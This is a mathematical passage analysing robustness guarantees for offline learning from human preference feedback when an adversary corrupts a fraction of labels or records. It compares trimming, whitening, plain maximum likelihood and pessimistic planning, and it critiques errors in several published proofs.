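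The guarantee still holds because trimming can remove at most εn honest records, which usually does damage of the same order as reversing them. Mandal and colleagues prove that the procedure ends near a stationary point, where a small step toward θ⋆ would barely improve the fit to the kept records. Their error bound needs only this property, so it holds even if the procedure does not find the best set S. The proof must allow for the most harmful way of dropping honest records, which adds a factor of exp(√log(1/(2δε))), where δ is the allowed failure probability. At δ = 5%, the factor is about 14 for ε = 1% and about 30 for ε = 0.01%. The bound therefore shrinks by a factor of about 47 when ε shrinks by a factor of 100, and the paper writes this slower-than-linear rate as ε^(1−o(1)).

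### Whitening and filtering altered features

Trimming alone offers little protection against altered features. Suppose the only unknown parameter is θ⋆ = 0.5 and every clean record has x = 1. Changing 1% of the records from wins to losses lowers the estimate to about 0.46. Replacing 1% of the records with ones that have x = 100 and a label of 0 lowers it to about −0.02, because each of these can have up to 100 times the influence of a clean record.

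The alternating procedure does not recover from this. Under θ̂ = −0.02, the planted labels have probability 87%, while the clean labels all have probability close to 50%. The planted records now fit best, so the procedure keeps them and drops clean records. Removing the planted records would give a better overall fit, but the alternating steps never reach that solution.

In the current version of their paper, Mandal and colleagues therefore clean the features before fitting the reward. Whitening rescales the features by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so that clean data have a spread of 1 in every direction. Filtering then searches for a direction with a much larger spread, removes the records responsible, and repeats until no such direction remains.

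The covariance estimate must also be robust. If it treated the planted records like any others, the whitened data would by construction have a spread of exactly 1 in every direction, and the filter would detect nothing. In the example, the ordinary estimate of the average squared feature is about 101 instead of 1. Whitening with it would shrink the planted value from 100 to about 10 and the clean values to about 0.1. A robust estimate stays close to 1, so the planted records still stand out after whitening.

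The filter relies on a property called stability. In whitened clean data, removing any fraction ε of the records changes the average in any direction by at most order ε√log(1/ε) and the spread by at most order ε log(1/ε), apart from factors that depend on coverage. Excess spread well beyond this must come from altered records. Altered records can pass the filter only if they add little to the spread, so together they can shift the average by at most order ε√log(1/ε).

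This protection requires a lot of data. The theorem that Mandal and colleagues cite for robust covariance estimation assumes that the features have few extreme values in any direction, and it needs a number of records polynomial in dᵗ, where d is the number of features in the regression and t is about log(1/ε). For 200 features and t = 4, dᵗ alone is 1.6 billion. The sample size condition in the paper's main theorem for uniform coverage grows only linearly with d, so it appears to omit this requirement.

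### Ordinary maximum likelihood when only labels change

If the adversary can alter labels but not features, none of this machinery is necessary. Zhou and colleagues use ordinary maximum likelihood. (Their theorems also cover labels with added privacy noise; without it, their loss is the usual one.) They scale the features so that x has length at most 1, and they minimize

L̂(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [z log σ(xᵀθ) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(xᵀθ))] over all θ of length at most B.

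The matrix of second derivatives of this loss is (1/n) Σ σ′(xᵀθ)xxᵀ. It depends on the features but not the labels, so reversing labels can change the slope of the loss but not its curvature. Since σ′ is never below the curvature constant γ, the curvature is at least γΣ̂ everywhere, where Σ̂ = (1/n) Σ xxᵀ. The error bound follows in three steps.

**Curvature.** Let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆. Between θ⋆ and θ̂, the slope of the loss in direction Δ rises by at least γΔᵀΣ̂Δ. At θ̂ this slope cannot be positive, or a step back toward θ⋆ would lower the loss. Therefore

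γΔᵀΣ̂Δ ≤ −∇L̂(θ⋆)ᵀΔ.

**Splitting the gradient.** The negative gradient at θ⋆ is the sum of two vectors:

c = (1/n) Σ (z − y)x and e = (1/n) Σ (y − σ(xᵀθ⋆))x.

The vector e is sampling noise, which averages to zero and shrinks like 1/√n. The vector c comes from the adversary and is a sum of at most εn nonzero terms, each of length at most 1/n, so ‖c‖ ≤ ε.

**Coverage.** Under uniform coverage, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is at least ξ/2 with probability at least 1 − δ once n ≥ 8 log(d/δ)/ξ. For d = 10, ξ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, about 424 comparisons are enough. The left side of the curvature inequality is then at least γξ‖Δ‖²/2, and the right side is at most (‖c‖ + ‖e‖)‖Δ‖. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives, for some constant C,

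‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ (2/(γξ)) · (ε + C√(log(1/δ)/n)).

In the toy dataset, the clean counts match the true probabilities exactly, so e = 0. Both eigenvalues of Σ̂ are 0.5, and with B = 2.20 the smallest slope is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The inequality then limits the error to 0.1/(0.09 × 0.5) = 2.2. The actual error in B's reward was 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, which is within this limit.

The earlier lower bound shows that no estimator can avoid an error of order ε/ξ in the worst case, so ordinary maximum likelihood already has the best possible dependence on ε and ξ. Unlike trimming, it also doesn't require knowing ε. According to Zhou and colleagues, the trimmed estimator of Awasthi and colleagues has an error of order ε log(1/ε) under label corruption, which is 4.6 times worse at ε = 1% if the constants are equal. Although trimming is designed for corrupted data, its guarantee is weaker because logistic regression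 already limits the influence of any one label, and dropping uncorrupted records adds error.

The same proof extends to altered features if they also have length at most 1. Replacing a fraction ε of the records changes the gradient at θ⋆ by at most 2ε and lowers the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ by at most ε. If ξ > 2ε, the error is at most (2ε + ‖e‖)/(γ(ξ/2 − ε)). So under uniform coverage, a learner who knows the length limit can discard any record that exceeds it and keep a guarantee of order ε without whitening. Filtering can still help when there are many features, because planted vectors can all point the same way at full length, while a typical clean vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions has a component of only about 0.1 in any given direction.

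### Why the same flips count as ε or √ε

Without uniform coverage, the ordinary distance ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ can stay large no matter how much clean data there is. Zhou and colleagues' other theorem therefore uses the data-weighted distance that defines the confidence set for pessimism, √(ΔᵀAΔ), where Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ and A = Σ̂ + λI. This distance gives little weight to directions that the comparisons rarely cover.

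The first two steps of the proof carry over, except that √(cᵀA⁻¹c) now measures the adversary's contribution. Stack the feature differences as the rows of a matrix X, and let b be the vector of label changes z − y. Then c = Xᵀb/n and

cᵀA⁻¹c = bᵀMb, where M = XA⁻¹Xᵀ/n².

No eigenvalue of M exceeds 1/n, and b has at most εn entries equal to 1 or −1, so bᵀb ≤ εn. The product is at most ε, and its square root is at most √ε. The resulting bound is

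√(ΔᵀAΔ) ≤ C · (√ε/γ + (1/γ)√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ).

Suppose a share q of the comparisons lies along one direction, and the adversary reverses 1% of all labels, all of them on those comparisons. Σ̂ equals q in that direction. The vector c has length ε for every q, but its weighted size is ε/√q when λ is negligible.

| Share q of the data | Ordinary length of c | Weighted size of c |
|---|---|---|
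| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last row reaches √ε because the adversary controls every label in that direction. Under uniform coverage with ξ above ε, no such direction exists, and the weighted size is at most about ε/√ξ. In the ordinary norm, low coverage loosens the bound later, when the proof divides by ξ.

The bound on the data-weighted distance gives the radius Γ that a pessimistic method needs when labels may be corrupted. With ε = 1%, B = 1, d = 10 and δ = 5%, the corruption term is 0.51 before the constant C. At 10,000 comparisons the noise term is 0.18, so collecting more data would do little to shrink the radius.

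### The curvature constant

If x has length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, reward differences lie between −B and B. The logistic function is flattest at the two ends of this range, so

γ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

| Reward bound B | Win rate at a difference of B | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

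The constant 1/γ converts an error in win rates into an error in rewards. Lowering a win rate by 0.1 percentage points changes the estimated reward difference by 0.14 when the two responses' rewards differ by 5, but by 0.004 when their rewards are equal.

A large B can therefore make the bound useless. With ε = 1%, ξ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the error is at most ε/(γξ), which is 0.51 for B = 1 and 15 for B = 5. The bound of 15 rules out no errors, because two vectors of length at most 5 are never more than 10 apart.

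But γ is the slope for the most lopsided comparison that the assumptions allow, and most comparisons in a dataset may be much closer to even. In the toy dataset, reversing 20 labels causes an error of 1.35 when they involve B, which usually wins, and only 0.85 when they involve C, which wins half the time. The bound uses the smaller slope for both.

### A missing factor in a published proof

The first version of Mandal and colleagues' paper, from February 2024, had no factor like 1/γ in its bound for uniform coverage. Zhou and colleagues traced the omission to one reversed inequality. The proof needed a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function but used 1/4, which is the largest slope and occurs only at a reward difference of zero. Correcting the inequality introduces γ, so the error bound must contain 1/γ.

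Mandal and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in May 2025 and replaced the faulty step in the current version, dated July 2026. In the comparison below, E is exp(√log(1/(2δε))) and C₁ is a constant.

| Part of the proof | February 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on the slope | 1/4 | e^(−2L)/4 |
| Limit on the pull of altered records | εL, assuming that altered features have length at most L | order εL√log(1/ε)/ξ, after filtering |
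| Bound on ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ | ε(3 + C₁E)/(ξ/4 − ε) | ε·e^(2L)(3/ξ + C₁E)/(ξ/4 − ε) |

The revision answers the main objection. The inequality now has the right direction. The paper's Theorem 3.3 contains the factor e^(2L), so the two groups agree that the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

The size of the exponent still looks wrong. The new step assumes that |xᵀθ| ≤ L, and its arithmetic would also hold up to 2L. But the procedure searches over every θ of length up to √(Hd), so |xᵀθ| can reach L√(Hd). For H = 20 and d = 10 this is about 14L, so an exponent of 2L is too small. A simple repair seems to be to assume that true reward differences stay within 2L and search only over parameters that satisfy this limit. If the differences stay within L, the paper's factor is larger than necessary, because 1/γ is then only about e^L.

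Theorem 3.3 and its proof also differ on coverage. The last line of the proof contains the term 3/ξ, which adds an error of order ε/ξ², while the theorem has only ε/ξ. The term could matter in practice, since at ξ = 0.1 it is 30, compared with E ≈ 14 at ε = 1% and δ = 5%. Neither problem changes how the bound depends on ε when coverage and the reward range are fixed. Ordinary maximum likelihood avoids both problems when only labels change, because its derivation includes the limit B and divides by ξ only once.

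### Treating bad labels as sparse outliers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3M, which adds an offset aᵢ to the reward difference in each comparison i to correct for corrupted labels. R3M minimizes the usual negative log-likelihood plus a penalty μ Σ|aᵢ|, alternating between fitting the reward and updating the offsets. The penalty keeps most offsets at exactly zero, so the nonzero ones mark suspect labels.

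For a fixed reward, the best offset is zero unless the model gives the observed label a probability below 1 − μ. Below that probability, the offset holds the record's pull at μ times the length of x, whereas trimming would remove the pull entirely. In the toy dataset with 20 of B's wins reversed, setting μ = 0.6 raises B's estimated reward from 0.85 to 1.06, compared with 1.95 under trimming. On the clean data, the same setting raises the estimate from 2.20 to 2.64, while trimming raises it to the length limit.

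Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward estimate converges to the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, the dataset could grow from a million comparisons to a hundred million while the number of corrupted labels grows from 1,000 to 10,000. The fraction of corrupted labels then tends to zero, so the result does not cover an adversary who controls a fixed 1% of the labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that the paper also gives no guarantee for a policy trained on the estimated reward.

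## What can be guaranteed when the data cover every direction?

Under uniform coverage, the error of a reward estimate is of order ε/ξ, or close to it. To find a good policy in a problem with several steps, the learner must also work out which actions lead to rewarding states, and an adversary may have altered the trajectories that show this. Mandal and colleagues prove that the loss is still almost proportional to ε. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is proportional to ε in single-step problems where the adversary changes only the labels.

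### Splitting the data three ways

The first algorithm in Mandal and colleagues' paper takes as input a corrupted dataset, the value of ε, and an offline reinforcement learning method that tolerates corruption. It has four steps.

1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to compute a robust estimate of the covariance of the feature differences.
3. Whiten and filter the feature differences in the second part, then fit the reward parameters θ̂ by trimmed maximum likelihood.
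4. Assign the reward φ(s, a)ᵀθ̂_h to each state and action at step h, and run the offline method on the trajectories in the third part.

The paper's text still describes two halves, one for rewards and one for planning. The third part supplies the covariance estimate that whitening needs.

The adversary acts before the split, so it cannot target one part. If 300 of 30,000 comparisons are corrupt, each part usually gets between 84 and 116 of them. But only the labels in the second part affect the result, so two thirds of the human judgments go unused.

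### Planning from altered transitions

False transitions can mislead a learner that knows the rewards exactly. Suppose action A leads to a state worth 1 with probability 60% and otherwise to a state worth 0, while action B always leads to a state worth 0.5. If 5% of the records at this step use A, an adversary who alters 1% of all records can change a fifth of A's records to show the state worth 0 instead of the state worth 1. A then appears to reach the better state only 40% of the time, so the learner picks B and loses 0.1 on average.

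For planning, Mandal and colleagues use robust least-squares value iteration, a method from Zhang and colleagues. It works backward from the last step, estimating the total reward still to come from each state.

1. Split the data at random into H subsets, one per step, and set the value of every state after step H to zero.
2. Starting with h = H, give each record in subset h a target, which is its reward plus the estimated value V̂ of the next state.
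3. Fit the targets as a linear function of φ(s, a) with a regression method that tolerates corrupted records. Call the coefficients ŵ_h.
4. Estimate the value of each action as φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h, clipped to the range from 0 to H − h + 1.
5. Let the policy choose the action with the highest estimate, and use that estimate as the state's value. Then repeat from step 2 for h − 1.

In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in φ(s, a). The expected target is therefore linear in φ(s, a) for any V̂, so a linear fit is enough.

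Zhang and colleagues assume a regression method whose coefficient error is at most of order (noise level) × (ε/ξ + √(poly(d)/(ξ²m))) on m records, where poly(d) is a polynomial in d. They then prove that the policy's loss is at most 2H times the largest error in any estimated action value. The result is a loss of order

H³ε/ξ + H^(5/2)poly(d)/(ξ√N)

for N records, when the rewards themselves carry no noise. One factor of H comes from the size of the targets and one from adding up errors over the steps. The third allows for all the altered records landing in one subset. With 20 steps and ε = 1%, that subset would be 20% corrupt, which is extremely unlikely after a random split of a large dataset, so a sharper proof could probably remove this factor.

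Robust regression matters most in the original setting, where an adversary can record very large rewards. Here the learner computes the rewards itself and clips the values, so altering the next state changes a regression target by at most about H. Ordinary least squares would also have a corruption error of order Hε/ξ if altered features are subject to the same length limit as clean ones and ε is well below ξ.

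The method can subtract a penalty for uncertainty in step 4, but Zhang and colleagues set it to zero under uniform coverage. Since φ(s, a) has length at most 1, an error of 0.05 in the coefficients changes the estimated value of any action by at most 0.05, even if the action rarely appears in the data. No action's value can be greatly overestimated, so choosing the action with the highest estimate is safe. This depends on uniform coverage. For problems in which only a few of many features matter, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) shows that methods of this type can succeed under uniform coverage but can fail when the data cover only a single policy.

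### Adding the two errors

Let V^π(θ) be the expected total reward of policy π when the reward parameters are θ, and V*(θ) the highest value any policy can reach. The planner returns a policy π̂ that is within f(ε) of the best policy for the estimated rewards. Its loss under the true rewards is the sum of three differences:

V*(θ⋆) − V^π̂(θ⋆) = [V*(θ⋆) − V*(θ̂)] + [V*(θ̂) − V^π̂(θ̂)] + [V^π̂(θ̂) − V^π̂(θ⋆)].

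The middle bracket is the planner's error, at most f(ε). The other two come from the reward estimate. Mandal and colleagues bound the first bracket by √(Hd) · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ and the last by the smaller quantity √H · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖. Inserting their bound on the reward error, and rounding the last bracket up to the size of the first, gives Theorem 3.3. If ξ ≥ 5ε and the dataset is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

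gap ≤ f(ε) + 2C₁√(Hd) · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))).

L bounds the norm of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H, and C₁ is a constant. The factor e^(2L) corresponds to 1/γ, and the doubts about the reward bound's exponent and the bound's dependence on ξ also apply here.

The factor √d in the reward term is unnecessary. The best policy for the true rewards is also available under the estimated ones, so the first bracket is at most the change in that policy's value. This change is at most √H · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖, by the paper's argument for the third bracket. With H = 20, d = 10 and a reward error of 0.1, the first and third brackets together contribute at most 0.9, compared with 2.8 in the theorem.

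Proposition 3.5 combines the theorem with robust least-squares value iteration:

gap ≤ C · ((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ) · ε · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))), for a constant C.

This is looser than the theorem requires, because the exponential, which arises only in reward estimation, now also multiplies the planner's H³. For H = 20, d = 10, L = √20, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, keeping the two terms separate makes the bound more than 500 times smaller, ignoring constants.

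Even the sharper form does not match the known lower bound. At the best possible coverage, ξ is of order 1/d and the planner's term is of order H³dε, while the lower bound is of order Hdε.

### The exponent 1 − o(1) and the sample size

In the rate ε^(1−o(1)), the o(1) term tends to zero as ε does. Ignoring δ, the extra factor exp(√log(1/ε)) equals ε^(−1/√log(1/ε)), so the combined exponent is 1 − 1/√log(1/ε). This exponent is 0.53 at ε = 1%, 0.67 at 0.01% and still only 0.73 at 0.0001%.

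The rate is thus far from linear at realistic levels of corruption. Here it is compared with √ε, the usual rate under weaker coverage, with δ = 5% and all other factors left out.

| ε | ε · exp(√log(1/(2δε))) | √ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| 0.01% | 0.0030 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000055 | 0.0010 |

The nearly linear rate is the smaller one only when ε is below about 0.36%.

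The bounds contain no term for sampling error because they apply only to datasets so large that corruption dominates. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√N, so it falls below ε once N exceeds a multiple of 1/ε². Theorem 3.3 requires N to be at least of order H^(3/2)(d + log(1/δ))/ε², which for H = 20, d = 10, δ = 5% and ε = 1% is about 12 million comparisons, up to a constant. Cleaner data require more comparisons, about 1.2 billion at ε = 0.1%. A learner with fewer comparisons can still apply the theorem with a larger ε, since a dataset with 0.1% corruption also satisfies the assumption of at most 1%, but the bound is then no better than it would be for data with 1% corruption.

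### One step and corrupted labels only

Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 6.2 covers the linear bandit, the single-step model. The learner fits the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood and chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Without privacy noise, if n ≥ 8 log(d/δ)/ξ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ C · (ε/(γξ) + (1/(γξ))√(log(1/δ)/n)).

The proof takes one line because the gap is at most twice the error of θ̂, and the curvature argument for logistic regression already bounds that error.

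The corruption term is exactly linear in ε, and the sampling term is explicit, so the bound also applies to small datasets and clean ones. The required sample size and the algorithm do not depend on ε, and the estimate uses all the labels.

In exchange, the theorem no longer covers an adversary who replaces the responses being compared, as a dishonest data supplier could. It still covers a dishonest annotator who sees every record and chooses which εn labels to falsify. The limitation matters less for single-step problems, because discarding feature differences that are too long restores a guarantee of order ε when ξ is well above 2ε.

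Problems with several steps still need a planner that is robust to false transitions, but the three-part split of the gap does not require trimming. If the features have bounded length, ordinary maximum likelihood could also supply θ̂ in Mandal and colleagues' algorithm, which would remove the factor exp(√log(1/(2δε))) and the need for whitening. Neither paper states this combination as a theorem.

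### How demanding is uniform coverage?

Learning a policy over several steps requires two kinds of coverage. The learner estimates rewards from differences between trajectories but estimates transitions from the trajectories themselves, as Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. If both trajectories in every comparison start with the same action, the learner can estimate where that action leads but learns nothing about its reward.

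In a linear MDP, the condition on differences cannot hold as Mandal and colleagues write it. The probabilities of all next states sum to 1 and are linear in φ(s, a), so there is a vector m with φ(s, a)ᵀm = 1 for every state and action. The difference between any two feature vectors is therefore orthogonal to m, so the covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. Moving θ_h along m only adds the same constant to every reward at step h, which changes neither the labels nor the ranking of policies. Requiring the data to cover only the remaining directions, and keeping θ̂ within them, should repair the result. Zhou and colleagues impose this kind of restriction by requiring the entries of θ⋆ to sum to zero.

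Mandal and colleagues' condition for transitions has a similar flaw when H is at least 2, because m at one step and −m at another cancel in every trajectory. Nika and colleagues avoid this flaw by stating the condition for each step separately, but their condition on differences needs the same repair.

The number of features, d, imposes a harder limit. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the average squared length of x. If x has length at most 1, this sum is at most 1, so the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 1/d. Rescaling the features doesn't remove the limit. If each coordinate may be as large as 1, ξ can stay constant as d grows, but one altered label can then shift the estimate √d times as far, and an error in θ̂ can reduce the reward by √d times as much. The two factors of √d multiply, so the loss can again be of order dε.

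For language models, the single-step bound is usually the relevant one. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so the learner knows the transitions and does not need to estimate them from data that may be corrupted. In a conversation over several turns, the learner does not know the transitions, because they depend on the user's replies.

But uniform coverage is a poor assumption for language data. Suppose the features are 4,096 numbers from a network's last hidden layer. Then ξ is at most 0.024%, and the corruption term is too large to be useful unless fewer than about one label in 4,096 is corrupt. Even at this ideal coverage, Theorem 6.2 needs about 370,000 comparisons at δ = 5%. Real coverage would be worse, since responses to the same prompt tend to differ in only a limited number of ways. If 100 directions held 90% of the variation, the other 3,996 would share 10%,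 and ξ would be at most 0.0025%. An adversary could then control all the information about the rarest direction by altering the equivalent of two or three labels in 100,000.

Projecting the features onto 20 directions would raise the largest possible ξ to 5%, but the true reward is less likely to be linear in 20 features than in 4,096. Mandal and colleagues call uniform coverage a strong assumption, because the behavior policies may never produce features in some directions. The assumption is more plausible for a control task with about ten hand-chosen features and deliberately varied trajectories.

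## What can be guaranteed when the data cover only a good policy?

Without uniform coverage, parts of the reward estimate can be badly wrong no matter how many comparisons are collected. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if people compared only A with B, the fit can give C any reward that the length limit on θ allows, and a policy that maximizes the reward estimated with θ̂ may choose C.

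Pessimistic methods handle this case on clean data by evaluating each policy under the least favorable reward in a confidence set. Mandal and colleagues extend the idea to multi-step problems in which an adversary can alter whole records, and Zhou and colleagues extend it to single-step problems in which only labels are corrupted. Without uniform coverage, the best rate in either paper is √ε.

### A confidence set built from the likelihood

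Let ℓ(θ) be the average log-likelihood of the recorded labels under θ. Lemma 4.2 of Mandal and colleagues bounds how much better the trimmed estimate θ̂ can fit the N corrupted comparisons than the true parameters do. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ⋆) ≤ 6εH√d + c(d/N)log(HN/δ), for a constant c.

We call the right-hand side the slack, ζ. The confidence set Θ contains every θ of length at most √(Hd) with ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ̂) − ζ, so it contains θ⋆ with high probability.

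The proof bounds the contributions of altered and clean records separately. Trajectory features have length at most √H, so two allowed parameter vectors can differ by at most 2H√d in the log-likelihood they give one record. The altered records therefore contribute at most 2εH√d to the average. On the clean records, no θ exceeds the average log-likelihood of θ⋆ by more than the sampling term. The remaining 4εH√d allows for the effects of trimming, but it is unnecessary because no θ fits the data better than the maximum likelihood estimate, and 2εH√d plus the sampling term already bounds that estimate's advantage over θ⋆.

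A slack of order ε allows reward errors of order √ε, because the log-likelihood is nearly flat around its maximum. If two responses have equal rewards, an error of Δ in their reward difference lowers the log-likelihood of that comparison by about Δ²/8. A slack of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.28 if every comparison involves this pair, and about 0.9 if a tenth of comparisons do.

### Pessimism as a convex problem

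Write m(π) for the average trajectory features of policy π. Its value under θ is V^π(θ) = m(π)ᵀθ, and R(θ) is the value of a baseline policy. The pessimistic policy solves

max over π of min over θ in Θ of V^π(θ) − R(θ).

In a single-step problem a learner can maximize the inner minimum directly. With several steps this is harder, because the minimum is not a sum of separate rewards for each step, and ordinary planning methods need such a sum. Mandal and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum. The objective is linear in θ and in the policy's visit probabilities, so the swap does not change its value. The problem becomes

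min over θ in Θ of V*(θ) − R(θ), where V*(θ) = max over π of m(π)ᵀθ.

For a fixed θ, computing V*(θ) is an ordinary planning problem with known rewards, and robust planners for it already exist.

The search over θ is a convex problem. V* is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. With the three responses, for example, V* is 1 at θ = (1, 0) and at θ = (0, 1), and 0.5 halfway between them. The logarithm of the logistic function is concave, so ℓ is concave and the set Θ is convex. A method that keeps moving downhill within Θ therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

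### Searching with noisy values

Moving downhill on V* requires a gradient, or a subgradient where V* has a kink. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. Robust least-squares value iteration, the planner from the previous section, returns only a policy and an estimate V̂(θ) of V*(θ), so Algorithm 3 estimates the slope from values of V̂.

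1. Split the comparisons into two halves. Fit θ̂ and build Θ from one half, and keep the other for planning.
2. Start from any θ₀ in Θ.
3. At iteration t, draw K random directions u₁, …, u_K from a normal distribution. For each one, run the planner on the rewards θ_t + ℓ₀u_k, where ℓ₀ is a small probe length.
4. Compute how much V̂ changed from its value at θ_t, and subtract the change in the baseline's value. Divide by ℓ₀, multiply by u_k, and average over the K directions.
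5. Take a small step against this estimated slope. If the result lies outside Θ, move it to the nearest point of Θ.
6. After T iterations, average the θ_t to get θ̄, run the planner on θ̄, and return its policy.

If each value can be wrong by f, the slope between two points a probe length ℓ₀ apart can be wrong by 2f/ℓ₀. A longer probe reduces this error but blurs the kinks in V*, which adds an error of up to about Gℓ₀, where G is the steepest slope of V*. Leaving out factors of dimension, the total error for f = 0.1 and G = 1 is 2.1 at ℓ₀ = 0.1, about 0.89 at ℓ₀ = 0.45, and 1.2 at ℓ₀ = 1. The total is smallest at ℓ₀ = √(2f/G), where it equals 2√(2fG). An error of f in the values therefore leads to an error of order √f in the result of the search.

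Theorem 4.3 gives the full bound. With κ again the relative condition number and γ the curvature constant,

gap ≤ f + 8√f · (Hd)^(1/4) + (c/γ)√κ · (√(εH) · d^(1/4) + √((d/N)log(HdN/δ))).

The final term is the price of pessimism, and its √ε comes from the slack in Θ. The planner's own error f is of order H²d√(κε) when data are plentiful, so √f is of order ε^(1/4). Inserting f gives Proposition 4.5:

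gap ≤ Õ((1/γ)H²d√(κε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4)), where Õ hides constants and logarithms.

The fourth-root term has the worse rate, but it is larger than the other term only when corruption is very rare. For H = d = 10, with κ, 1/γ and the hidden factors set to 1, the two terms are equal at ε = 0.01%. At ε = 1%, the fourth-root term is 32 and the other is 100.

Even with noisy values, a learner could avoid the fourth root by evaluating V̂ − R on a very fine grid and taking the lowest point, which would be within about 2f of the true minimum. But Θ has dH dimensions, 100 in this example, so the grid would be impossibly large.

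### Trillions of planner calls

Algorithm 3 is also far too slow to run. The paper's summary table gives its number of planner calls as H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³, up to constants and logarithms. For H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is

31.6 × 100,000 × 1,000,000 ≈ 3.2 trillion.

At one call per second, the search would take about 100,000 years.

The formula also contains mistakes. Multiplying the factors in the proof gives H^(7/2), not H^(3/2), which raises the count to about 320 trillion. The proof also counts d unknowns, although the reward has dH, and uses ε in place of the planner's error f from the underlying theorem. These last two corrections cancel at f = 0.1.

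Theorem 4.3 requires at least as many comparisons as planner calls. That requirement looks unnecessary, because every call uses the same half of the data. A planner guarantee that held for all rewards at once would remove it.

### Average features as a subgradient

The loss of precision disappears if the planner also reports the average features of its policy. Suppose π is within f of the best policy for θ. For any other parameters θ′,

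V*(θ′) ≥ m(π)ᵀθ′ = m(π)ᵀθ + m(π)ᵀ(θ′ − θ) ≥ V*(θ) − f + m(π)ᵀ(θ′ − θ).

So m(π) is a subgradient of V* at θ, up to an error of f. Finding it doesn't require dividing by a probe length, so the error stays at f instead of growing to √f.

Algorithm 4 runs the same search, but its slope is m(π) minus the baseline's average features. The printed update adds the baseline's features, which must be a sign error, since the objective subtracts R. Theorem 5.1 bounds the gap by 2f plus the same pessimism term as before. The number of planner calls falls to order 1/(εν), where ν is the generalized coverage ratio, or about 100 calls for ε = 1% and ν = 1.

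The difficulty is estimating m(π), because the learner has to predict which states a new policy would visit using transitions that an adversary may have altered. Algorithm 7 does this by adapting a primal–dual method developed for clean data in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Neu and colleagues, 2024).

### The primal–dual planner

Planning can be written as a linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are q_h(s, a), the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. The program maximizes expected reward under three constraints:

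- The probabilities at step 1 match the starting distribution.
- The probability of being in a state at step h + 1 equals the total probability of moving there from step h.
- No probability is negative.

In a linear MDP, the expected reward and the next-state probabilities depend on q_h only through the average features λ_h, the sum of q_h(s, a)φ(s, a) over states and actions. This vector has d entries even when there are infinitely many states. The dual variable w_h also has d entries, and φ(s, a)ᵀw_h acts as an estimate of the value of action a in state s. The solution is a saddle point, where changing λ alone cannot increase the objective and changing w alone cannot decrease it.

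The method replaces λ_h with Λ_hβ_h and searches over β_h, where Λ_h is the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ at step h in the data. Both slopes then become averages over records, and the learner doesn't need to know Λ_h during the search.

1. Divide the data into small random batches, and set some records aside for estimating Λ_h.
2. At each step h, let the policy choose actions with probability proportional to an exponential of φ(s, a)ᵀw_h.
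3. Move w_h to reduce the mismatch between two versions of the average features, one that follows from the previous step's transitions and one that β_h implies.
4. Move β_h along the average of φ(s, a) · (r + v(s′) − φ(s, a)ᵀw_h), where r is the reward and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. This favors actions whose outcomes are better than w_h predicts.
5. After many rounds, average the β_h, multiply by a robust estimate of Λ_h, and return the result as the policy's average features.

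In steps 3 and 4, the method replaces each ordinary average with a robust one. If honest records have a spread of σ in every direction, the robust average has an error of order σ√ε. This is the best possible rate when only the spread is known. For example, if 1% of the records lie at a distance of 10σ, they add only σ² to the variance but move the average by 0.1σ. Honest data could contain such outliers, so a method cannot safely remove them.

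The resulting planner error in Theorem 5.3 is of order νH²d^(3/2)√ε, so Algorithm 4 has an overall rate of √ε. The theorem requires at least H²d⁴ν⁴/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For H = d = 10, ν = 1 and ε = 1%, that is 10 billion comparisons.

The √ε term in the planner's error seems avoidable, because the maximum length of each record's contribution to a slope is known, as well as the spread. This maximum follows from features having length at most 1 and the search keeping w_h and β_h within fixed limits. As in reward estimation, a learner could discard records whose contributions exceed this maximum and average the rest, for an error of order ε times the maximum. The overall rate would still be √ε, because the confidence set for the rewards also contributes a √ε term.

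### The extra coverage assumption

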